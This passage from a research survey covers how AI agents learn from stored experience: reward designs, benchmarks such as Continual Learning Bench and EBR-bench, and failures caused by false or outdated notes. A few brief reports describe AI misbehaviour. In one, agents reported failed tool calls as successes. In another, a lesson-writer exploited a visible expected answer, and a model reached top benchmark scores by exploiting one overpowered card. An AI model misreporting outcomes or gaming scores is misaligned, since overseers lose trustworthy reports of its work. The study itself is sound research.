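Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, train one model both to act and to reflect, and it also keeps a store of lessons. After every attempt it estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate feeds into the reward for acting:

reward = R + max(0, φ − Φ)

where R is the ordinary reward for the task, φ is the model's estimate of how much it completed, and Φ is its best average success rate on that task so far. Suppose the model has never averaged more than 40 per cent on a shopping task. It finds the right shirt but buys the wrong colour, and rates this as 70 per cent complete. It then earns an extra 0.3 despite failing. Once it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the same failure earns nothing extra.

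In one version, training also rewards the reflection, but only for correctly predicting whether the attempt succeeded. Unlike Shalev and colleagues' replay, this version doesn't directly check whether the lesson is useful. The assumption is that a model that judges its attempts more accurately also writes better lessons about them.

The lessons' usefulness does count when the harness retrieves them. It scores each one by

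α · similarity + (1 − α) · (u + √(ln N / n))

where similarity compares the lesson's original task with the new one, u tracks how often tasks succeeded after the model read the lesson, n is how often the harness has retrieved it, N is the number of all retrievals, and α sets the balance. The square root gives rarely used lessons a chance, much as a gambler tries an unfamiliar slot machine. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, training without any lessons led to a success rate of 74.7 per cent. Adding lessons chosen by similarity alone lowered it to 70.1, while the full formula raised it to 78.6. The results with similarity alone varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a lesson from a similar task isn't necessarily a helpful one. Even u is a rough guide, since a lesson gets credit for every success that follows it, whether or not it helped.

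These are the success rates for Qwen-2.5-7B after ordinary reinforcement learning and after both versions of RetroAgent:

| Task | Ordinary training | RetroAgent, untrained reflection | RetroAgent, trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.3% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| WebShop | 66.9% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban | 11.2% | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| Minesweeper | 39.3% | 47.9% | 48.2% |

Only part of this improvement comes from reflection. RetroAgent also adds up the rewards within an attempt differently, and that change alone raises the WebShop result of ordinary training from 66.9 to 74.7 per cent, about half of the total gain. Trained reflection is also not always better. With a Llama model of similar size, it improved results on WebShop and Minesweeper but lowered them slightly on ALFWorld and from 39.1 to 24.5 per cent on Sokoban. Zhang and colleagues think the two training goals may interfere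 with each other.

RetroAgent also did well in rooms it hadn't seen and on Minesweeper boards with more mines than in training. These are new versions of familiar tasks, so they are a weaker test of transfer than moving a reflector from MiniHack to ALFWorld.

### Weight updates, and why agents mostly rely on text

RetroAgent changes its weights as well as its notes, so testing it without the notes gives an idea of how much the weights have absorbed. On WebShop, removing the notes lowered the first-try success rate of the version with trained reflection from 82.3 to 77.1 per cent. With three tries, the rate was 99 per cent either way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has largely absorbed what it learned. However, improved ordinary training reached 74.7 per cent on the first try, so removing the notes cuts RetroAgent's lead from 7.6 points to 2.4.

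Still, a lesson stored in the weights takes up no context, and the agent doesn't have to search for it. Training can also teach things that are hard to put into words, such as how to recognize an unpromising approach to a puzzle. But it usually needs a reward, and many real tasks don't come with a reliable one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by training agents on what happened after their own actions, without an external reward.

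A single lesson is much easier to work with as text than as a change to a model's weights. Shalev and colleagues give three reasons for putting experience in the prompt: it avoids the expense of retraining for each task, the model can learn from a handful of examples, and people can read what it has learned. Companies that rent a model through an API often can't change its weights.

Text is also easier to correct and to limit to particular users. Anthropic's memory service keeps every earlier version of a note, so a developer can see when the line about cents was added and restore the file if it was wrong. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a company can also give each user a separate store and make shared ones read-only. There is no comparable way to delete one fact from a model's weights and be sure that nothing else has changed. And if thousands of companies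 share the same model, a weight update teaching it that "refund amounts are in cents" would reach all of them, including those that record refunds in dollars.

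## Measuring whether agents improve with experience

An agent's notes can look sensible without improving its work, so researchers also have to measure the notes' effect. Suppose the finance agent gets 4 of 10 totals right in its first week and 7 of 10 in its second. It may have learned how the database works, or the second week's requests may have been easier. If the requests had been harder, its score could have fallen even though its notes helped. A high score doesn't prove learning either, because a strong model may get 9 of 10 right every week by working out each answer from scratch.

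### Gain over a stateless baseline

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each agent through the same tasks twice. In one run, the agent carries its history or notes from each task to the next. In the other, the stateless baseline, they wipe everything after each task. The gain on task t is the difference between the two scores:

gₜ = stateful scoreₜ − stateless scoreₜ

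Task difficulty and the model's general skill affect both scores, so subtracting one score from the other largely removes their influence and leaves the contribution of experience.

Raw gains are hard to compare, because an agent whose baseline is 0.90 out of 1 can't gain more than 0.10. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

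If the finance agent averages 0.55 with its notes and 0.40 without them, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 per cent of the possible improvement. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 has the same normalised gain, though its raw gain is a third as large. The measure comes from education research, where Richard Hake used it in the 1990s to compare physics courses.

### Recall and learning

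Many tests of agent memory, such as LoCoMo and LongHealth, give a system a long history and then ask about details in it. Such a test might give the finance agent months of messages and ask what total the accountant reported for last quarter's refunds. The answer, $48,125, is in the text, so a good search function is enough to find it.

A learning test would instead have the agent report this quarter's total refunds. No message contains that total, and the agent gets it right only if it has worked out from the accountant's correction that the column holds cents. An agent could quote the correction word for word and still report a total 100 times too high, while an agent with a saved function that divides by 100 could get the total right without being able to say who made the correction.

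Adding a stateless baseline to a recall test doesn't make it a test of learning. An agent can't know what the accountant wrote in a message it has never seen, so almost any form of storage would produce a large gain over that baseline.

*SCLATE* (2026) makes two recall tests more realistic by splitting each conversation into sessions on successive simulated days and stopping the agent's process between sessions. The agent then has to use its memory to carry facts from one session to the next. But the questions and answers stay the same, so a good score still shows only that the agent stored and retrieved the facts.

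### How Continual Learning Bench works

Researchers can't test learning just by giving an agent a series of ordinary benchmark questions. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a talk transcript, Asawa gives the example of a mathematics exam, where solving the first problem hardly helps with the second. An agent that doesn't improve on such a series may have had nothing to learn.

Asawa and colleagues therefore built their tasks from scratch and set three conditions for each one. Agents must have headroom, so they start well below the maximum score because they can't learn what they need to know from general training. The instances (the individual problems in a sequence) must share a hidden structure that an agent can discover. Earlier instances must also produce evidence about that structure, such as error messages or failed tests.

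Two of the researchers checked each task against these conditions. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early instances was useful later, and whether performance should measurably improve. Each round of expert review took 2.14 hours on average.

The database task closely resembles the finance agent's work. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews in an unfamiliar database with ten tables. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer after q queries scores

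1 − q / 15

A wrong answer scores 0. An agent that has learned the layout might need one query and score 0.93, while one that has to rediscover it might need six and score 0.60.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database, which introduces concept drift by making some of what the agent has learned false. Electronics get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that the agent remembers will still run without an error and return outdated prices. One table gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it. The agent is told about the migration, according to Asawa's talk, but has to work out which of its beliefs are still true.

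Claude Code did best on this task with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It averaged 0.55 with its history and 0.21 without it, a normalised gain of 43.6 per cent. The finance agent in the worked example above also scored 0.55, but its normalised gain was only 25 per cent because its baseline was higher.

### Results in six domains

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory design. They ran each of them five times, shuffling the instances where the task allowed it, except for OpenAI's Codex, which they generally ran only once because of the cost. These are eight of the combinations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

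| Memory design | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
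| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

The best system kept its full history in context, while ACE, the playbook design, had one of the lowest gains and the highest cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it outperformed ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it in both gain and cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, even the notepad had a higher gain than the full history, 9.4 per cent against 6.2 per cent.

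The average also hides large differences between the tasks. Applying the formula to the totals that Asawa and colleagues report gives these normalised gains for the best system:

| Task | Instances | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How demand grows for each kind of product and city | 71% |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | Its layout and units | 25% |
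| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing software | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23% |
| Predicting survival from a fictional disease | 20 datasets | Which factors matter across studies | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | How each of three opponents bets | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the 25.4 per cent, and without it the average would be about 16 per cent. Asawa and colleagues say that this system showed minimal gain in software, disease and poker. The totals support this for disease and poker, but in software the system closed about as much of the gap to a perfect score as it did in the database and radio tasks.

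The tasks with large gains may reward storing information more than drawing insights from it. In sales forecasting, the retailer's system deletes old data every year, so an agent without memory sees one year from one store, while an agent with memory may have several years from three. In the radio task, an agent benefits a great deal just from continuing to list a transmitter that has gone silent. Poker, by contrast, requires an inference, for example that an opponent who calls every bet will never fold to a bluff. In the disease task, an agent has to combine studies that measure different things and recruit different kinds of patients. It also gets no score between studies, which makes learning harder.

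Experts judged all six tasks learnable, but there are no published human results, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain a good analyst would achieve. Snorkel AI, which helps run the benchmark, says it is working on human baselines for some tasks.

The benchmark also has no results for the newest models. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems and none of Anthropic's Claude Fable models. The leaderboard's figures differ slightly from the paper's, so the ranking at the top is not firm. On the leaderboard, Claude Code ties with the full history at 24.1 per cent when both use Sonnet 4.6, and Mem0 leads the full history by 22.4 to 18.9 per cent when both use GPT-5.4.

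### Stability and plasticity

Two agents with the same gain may differ in stability, the ability to keep using old knowledge when circumstances change, and in plasticity, the ability to take in new information. An agent with too little stability forgets how the database works once it starts on another, while an agent with too little plasticity keeps using the old price column after the migration.

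Asawa and colleagues measure the two by dividing each sequence into stretches with the same conditions, such as the questions before and after the migration. On the first instance of a stretch, the agent has no feedback about the new conditions, so any gain must come from older knowledge and counts as stability. Gain on the remaining instances counts as plasticity. Each part is

share of instances × (stateful mean − stateless mean, on those instances) / (maximum − overall stateless mean)

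and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and full-history systems had the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

These comparisons between systems are fair, but the formula makes stability look small in every system. In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 start a new stretch, and the agent has no experience at question 1, so only question 21 can show stability. Because that is one question out of 40, even a perfect answer would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the normalised gain.

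The labels also depend on where a mistake happens rather than on its cause. In the fifteenth dataset of the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. It dismissed 28 of them as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate, although earlier studies had contained useful evidence. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity because the dataset came in the middle of a stretch. But the agent failed to use old knowledge, which is supposed to count as a failure of stability.

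Their example of a stability failure, in which an agent let the latest round outweigh everything it had seen before, is more convincing. In the sales task, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its overall score hardly changed, from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16 per cent a year, from 321 to 580.

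### AgentCL and the relation between tasks

Gain also depends on how much the tasks in a sequence have in common. Suppose earlier solutions help with only 10 of 100 tasks. A good memory raises the success rate on those 10 from 50 to 90 per cent, and a poor one raises it to 60. Over the whole sequence, the good memory adds 4 percentage points and the poor one adds 1, a difference that random variation could easily hide. If earlier solutions helped with all 100 tasks, the same memories would add 40 and 10 points.

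AgentCL, a framework by Shu and colleagues (2026), controls whether later tasks can reuse work from earlier ones. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it builds sequences of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning to test memory and the ability to combine earlier work. In the controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working. Shu and colleagues compare these with naive sequences, which are built without ensuring that anything is reusable. The controlled sequences showed clearer differences between memory designs than the naive ones, which did little to distinguish the designs.

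A study that finds no difference between two memory designs may therefore have used tasks with too little in common. But a large gain on tasks arranged to build on one another doesn't predict an equally large gain at work, where an accountant's requests, for example, aren't arranged that way.

### EBR-bench and practice at one game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests learning by having models play the same board game repeatedly. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses the first five in-game days of a wilderness adventure, which take an experienced person two to four hours. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives but has to find out what they are. By default, a model plays ten times and can keep notes, and only the last two playthroughs count.

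Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in July 2026, scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. A chart showing only final scores could have given the false impression that the newer models were better learners.

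The models played badly in ways that practice should have corrected. Threats remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, which leaves time for about 15 rounds a day, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than 8 rounds. The models also tried few of the 32 basic deck types, even though they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

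To find out whether poor notes were to blame, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player. With it, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained far below the expert's 20. So the models had trouble applying good lessons as well as writing them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

At the end of July, Epoch AI added a measure similar to gain:

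learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs without practice

In the two-playthrough runs, the model is prompted to score as high as it can immediately. These runs are a better baseline than the first playthrough of a ten-playthrough run, where a model may accept low scores early on to experiment. However, a model can still use what it learns in the first playthrough during the second, so the measure of improvement misses anything learned that quickly.

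Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 of them continued. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. People can't start again without their memories, so their learning score compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. Epoch AI accepts that this may exaggerate how much people learned, though the game records show no sign that anyone wasted their early playthroughs.

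Results changed quickly in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned it because it lets players skip much of the planning that the benchmark is meant to test. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two to three more.

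The latest results reverse the main finding from July. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July finding therefore applied only to the models of the time. Continual Learning Bench's results also look dated now, since the strongest models it tested came out in spring 2026 or earlier.

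### What each design can detect

EBR-bench is like having the finance agent prepare the same quarterly report ten times. This can show whether practice helps and how the agent compares with people, but not whether what it learned would help with another report. A model could improve on EBR-bench by noting where the game's objectives are, without becoming a better player.

Continual Learning Bench is more like answering 40 different questions about one company's database, with a migration halfway through. It can show whether an agent gains knowledge that applies to new questions and whether it corrects that knowledge when it becomes false. AgentCL is like a series of requests in which the third needs a function that the agent wrote for the first. Of the three, it is the best for comparing memory designs, because it ensures that remembering earlier work can help with later tasks.

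All three measure what this report calls EFFECT. They don't establish INITIATIVE, since an agent can improve a lot because its harness stored and retrieved everything. EBR-bench comes closest to measuring INITIATIVE, because models have to organise their own notes. Generality Labs audited the benchmark for Epoch AI and found that models' notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it wants to measure whether models do this by themselves, although its prompt encourages them to take notes.

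### Objections to gain

A system can have a large gain because its baseline is very low. In the disease task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest final score. Its score was below zero, so it would have done better by reporting each study's average survival for every group of patients. Its gain was high only because it scored even lower without its notes. Asawa acknowledges the problem in the talk and recommends looking at gain, reward and cost together.

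Normalising creates a different problem for strong systems. If the baseline score is 0.95 out of 1, a change of only 0.01 in the stateful score moves the normalised gain by 20 percentage points. As models improve, chance differences will therefore look like large successes or failures unless researchers make the tasks harder.

The measured gain also depends on what the baseline agent has. *SCLATE* tested ten models with several memory systems, and every memory configuration beat the same harness without memory. But an added memory system did worse than the harness's own built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. A company that already uses a harness with built-in memory needs to know the gain over that memory, which can be negative even when the gain over no memory is large. One model also recovered rules from earlier sessions with no memory system attached. This leak probably raised its baseline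 score and would make its gain from memory look too small.

The score with memory and the baseline score without it are both noisy. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, reasoning that the order of the tasks can't affect an agent that forgets them. But a model's answers also vary between runs for other reasons. In the results for each task, the error margins for gain are identical to those for reward, so they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline.

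The software task shows how much the baseline can matter. With GPT-5.4, ACE had a higher final score than Mem0, 11.6 to 11.1 out of 19, but Mem0's gain was nearly twice as large, 3.0 to 1.6, because its single baseline run scored 8.1 and ACE's scored 10.0. The two harnesses may differ that much without experience, or one of the runs may have been lucky. If both systems had the same baseline, ACE would have the larger gain.

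Running both agents on the same sequences reduces noise. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) compared agents on 27 pairs of coding sequences in random order, so that a helpful order would benefit both agents. An agent using its memory design scored 0.055 higher on average than one that never updated its memory. In Continual Learning Bench, the margins of error for normalised gain range from 2.5 to 9.1 percentage points, so an advantage of about 0.055 could easily go unnoticed.

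In EBR-bench, the point at which the system summarises a model's context can affect the score as much as learning does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its context was summarised at 250,000 tokens than when it was summarised near the model's limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The benchmark has 21 objectives, so these differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as large as the learning scores of most leading models in October. According to the audit, the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but tests models in conditions poorly suited to showing it.

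Gain also doesn't show how experience helped. The agent might have started from a better first attempt, explored more productively or chosen better among its results. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* separates these effects in a series of machine-learning research tasks by measuring how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, exploration and final outcome.

Finally, the sequences are short. Those in Continual Learning Bench have 12 to 120 instances, which favours systems that keep everything in context. Asawa notes that people continue learning over hundreds or thousands of tasks, and leaves open whether retaining the full history would still work well at that length. Among newer benchmarks, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles, but each of its 120 sequences has only five levels. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five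 domains, and reports that working through them in sequence generally helps, though the benefit varies widely by model and domain.

Short tests also penalise slow learners, because the average includes the earliest instances. An agent that needs 50 corrections to understand a database would show no gain in a test of 40 questions. If the finance agent handles ten requests a day, it would reach 50 corrections after a week.

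## When stored experience makes an agent worse

Gain can also be negative, because an agent that acts on a wrong note may do worse than one that starts from scratch. The note outlasts the session, so the agent can repeat the mistake until somebody corrects the file. Suppose the accountant rejects one of the finance agent's totals without saying why. The total is wrong because the agent left out refunds by cheque, but the agent guesses that the amounts are in cents, writes that down, and from then on divides correct figures by 100.

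### Lessons that were never true

To learn from a failure, an agent has to explain it correctly, and earlier models were bad even at spotting their own errors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, an answer key ended the process as soon as an answer was right. These are the percentages of correct answers to school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense:

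| | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing made the answers worse when the model had no answer key. The key keeps a model from changing a right answer, and on multiple-choice questions it also lets the model eliminate wrong options, so the last column is weak evidence of insight.

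A review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) · r > a · w

where a is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and w is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose the finance agent gets 80 of 100 totals right. A review that fixes 30 per cent of the wrong totals and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones gains six and loses eight.

Later models can catch some errors without outside help. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of open-weight models often corrected errors planted in their reasoning before they finished the answer. This test differs from the 2023 experiment because the models encountered the errors while they were still working. Self-correction of this kind doesn't solve the finance agent's problem, because a model checking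 its arithmetic has all the evidence in its context, while the agent's transcript contains nothing about cheques. If the accountant supplied the correct total, the agent could at least see that its own wasn't off by a factor of 100.

Even a reliable success signal can produce a false lesson when the agent succeeds by luck. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. The model that wrote the lessons could see that the expected answer was "N/A", and it advised giving that answer if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks, answered "N/A" and failed each in all eight attempts. The designers then hid the expected answers and excluded lucky successes, and the new lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars. With it, the agent solved the same three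 tasks in all eight attempts. Because the designers made both changes together, it isn't clear which one mattered.

An agent can also draw the same wrong lesson many times. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent had learned from many episodes to keep reading a paged list until a page had fewer items than the limit. It assumed a limit of 20, but the service sent 5 items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. The developers rewrote the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page was empty. The score on hard tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0. Human review fixed the rule, but only after the agent had started failing a task it used to solve.

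To test whether a suspect note harms an agent, researchers can delete it and measure the agent's performance again. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports such a test on an agent that built unusually low towers in a simulated world. According to its memory file, the agent couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

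### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first examined what happens when an agent saves its lessons without checking them. The lessons often helped with tasks like the one that had prompted them, but did harm in tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did the most harm. For the finance agent, "divide all amounts by 100" would be such a lesson.

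Their remedy treats each lesson as a hypothesis:

1. The agent states when the lesson applies, what to do differently and what result to expect.
2. It tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks: some that the lesson should help with, some that would expose an overly broad rule, and some that the agent already solves.
3. Software compares the results with and without the lesson, and stores it only if G ≥ η, F ≤ δ and D ≤ β. Here G is the average improvement on the first group, F is the failure rate on the second, and D is the average loss on the third. The designers set the limits η, δ and β.
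4. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable set of cases, the agent narrows its conditions and tests it once more.

With this procedure, only 3.6 per cent of the updates that agents stored were harmful, and the damage to tasks they could already do was 1.3 per cent. The method works only for tasks whose results software can check, and every lesson requires extra runs. A finance team might build such tasks from last year's closed accounts, where the correct totals are known.

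### Lessons that have stopped being true

Testing experience before storing it can't protect an agent from later changes, such as the database migration in Continual Learning Bench. In Bronsdon's everyday example, an agent reported that a vendor's approval was still pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how much harm such entries can do. They simulated 50 sequences of 160 tasks in which an agent has to pick the right tool. For a while the same tool keeps working, then a different one becomes correct without notice. These are the success rates after the full reversal:

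| What the memory does | Success |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry | 21.0% |
| Replaces an entry when a new choice succeeds | 21.0% |
| Stores nothing | 30.9% |
| Clears everything after a failure | 79.6% |
| Retires entries that new evidence contradicts | 95.0% |

Replacing entries didn't help because the agent went on following the old entry, and so rarely had a new success to replace it with. The best method counts how often new evidence supports an entry (s) and how often it contradicts it (f), and gives the entry a score of

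(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The method retires an entry whose score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before this rule retired it, so a second rule retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, once at least three outcomes are available. The method keeps retired entries in an archive so it can bring them back if the old conditions return.

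Fixed programs, not a language model, chose the tools in this test, so the figures show how each storage rule affects an agent that relies on its memory. A good model might stop relying on its memory sooner. The researchers also labelled which entries concern the same subject, which a real agent would have to work out itself. In another simulation, in which users changed their preferences, an agent that kept everything succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time after the reversal, compared with 83.7 per cent for an agent with no memory. The best version of the method removed this harm, reaching 87.2 per cent, but over the whole sequence it was only 0.2 percentage points better than no memory.

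An outdated fact can make a model less accurate even when the current fact is retrieved alongside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, including the current fact they needed. Replacing one of the unrelated statements with an outdated version of that fact cut accuracy from 100 to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5, and to 87.8 per cent for the newer Qwen3-14B.

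The obvious remedy is to overwrite old facts. When new facts arrive as plain statements, this works well: in a test that Zhou and colleagues ran with a DeepSeek model, simple overwriting scored 89.0 per cent, the same as their own method, and keeping everything scored 58.3. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) also recommends memories that overwrite for facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. But overwriting can discard things that the agent still needs:

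- In *AMBER* (2026), web agents that kept rewriting their memory usually lost an error message within two steps. They repeated each rejected action 1.95 times on average, against 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory.
- In *StaleBench* (2026), a model decided which neighbouring entries to keep, rewrite or delete whenever a new fact arrived. Outdated answers fell to 1.3 per cent, but for 13.3 per cent of facts no version turned up in the search results any more, because the model had deleted entries that the new fact didn't concern.

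Limiting the size of the memory seems less risky. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) reports that agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 tasks, while agents without it solved 39, and that limiting the memory's size did not reduce the number of tasks solved. Choosing carefully what to keep made a difference only when the experience contained noise.

Provenance, a record of where a note came from, helps only if the agent checks it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models that could check only a few sources often relied on an outdated note, even though a link led to the record that withdrew it. Rules for choosing which notes to check restored good decisions.

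*Experience Rot* (2026) traces the problem to poor monitoring. After using a tool successfully, agents stopped checking its results. When the tool then changed without notice, they reported failures as successes, and with incomplete documentation they did worse than agents that had never used it. Version labels and pointers to the documentation didn't reliably fix this, but checking the stored result did, though it required more calls to the model. For the finance agent, that would mean comparing one row with an invoice every time it uses the note about cents. Training may eventually make agents check more readily. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, reports the first evidence that training can reduce models' failure to use updated facts.

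### Interference from a growing harness

As an agent accumulates notes, developers also keep adding tools, written procedures called skills, and specialist agents that can take over part of a task. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these additions interfere with work that an agent could already do. The benchmark releases its 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents in 17 streams of three to six stages. Later stages don't remove or change anything, so everything an old task needs remains available.

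In the first test, the agent carries over no experience, so any loss comes from the larger harness alone. Adding tools lowered performance on earlier tasks by at most 5.3 per cent in relative terms, adding skills by at most 4.0 per cent and adding specialists by at most 34.7 per cent. The paper's overview figure gives larger drops of 12.1, 13.8 and 46.4 per cent, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but adding specialists caused the largest drop in both sets of figures. The 34.7 per cent also comes from a set of 63 tasks, of which the agent passed only about 4 per cent with the full pool of specialists, so a few tasks could change it a lot.

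Ke and colleagues looked at how the agent delegated work on a second, larger set of tasks. When the agent failed a task it used to solve, it had often stopped calling an old specialist that had contributed to its earlier success. For example, the finance agent might stop calling its currency specialist after acquiring three more specialists. Such omissions were more common than distraction by the new specialists, which occurred in a minority of these failures.

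The second test lets agents learn as the harness grows, with mixed results. When the set of tools grew, the best memory method raised the pass rate on business tasks from 30.2 to 38.6 per cent. On the other set of tasks, saving raw records of past work lowered the pass rate from 12.2 to 7.9 per cent and used nearly twice as many tokens. Some methods preserved old skills but made agents worse at new tasks. GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions, improved retention with growing tools, but on the other set it lowered performance on newly introduced tasks by 28.5 per cent.

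What the agent sees while it learns also matters. Showing it only the tools that each practice task required left the final pass rate about the same, at 39.1 per cent, and cut the learning time from 23.9 to 17.9 hours. With specialists, showing the whole pool from the beginning raised the pass rate from 18.5 to 20.3 per cent. Both differences in pass rate are small.

### Many tasks without a reset

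Experience can also harm an agent's performance within a single long session. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, giving them up to 20 office tasks or 40 software repairs in a row, with their conversation and files carrying over. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved about as many tasks as when they started each one fresh, but DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average.

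Stored experience can make an agent less consistent even when its average score barely changes. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50 per cent, but the first solves half the tasks in all three of three runs, while the second solves only about an eighth of them in all three. Froger and colleagues measured the share of tasks solved in every run, and it fell in eight of nine comparisons. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, it fell by 7.6 points while the average fell by only 0.2.

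Agents wrote 20 to 60 per cent fewer tokens once they had some history from earlier tasks. Some of this reduction was sensible, since they already knew the files. But they also reused their own shortcuts. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the limit carried over to later tasks. Runs with such scripts succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for runs with scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. This comparison is observational, so the difference may partly reflect more careful agents doing better in other ways.

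Even when agents could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, all three models did worse than with a fresh start, by 4.3 to 15.1 points. With a very small context window, the agents lost information they needed.

Froger and colleagues therefore trained a model under these conditions. Their method, Seq-RL, gives the model a session history of about 100,000 tokens, full of earlier successes and failures, and has it do six more tasks. The reward for task i is

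Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average r of the later tasks)

where r is the score on a single task. The model therefore earns a little more for leaving its files in a state that helps later. The training used only office tasks, but these are the success rates on software repairs:

| Training | Fresh start | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
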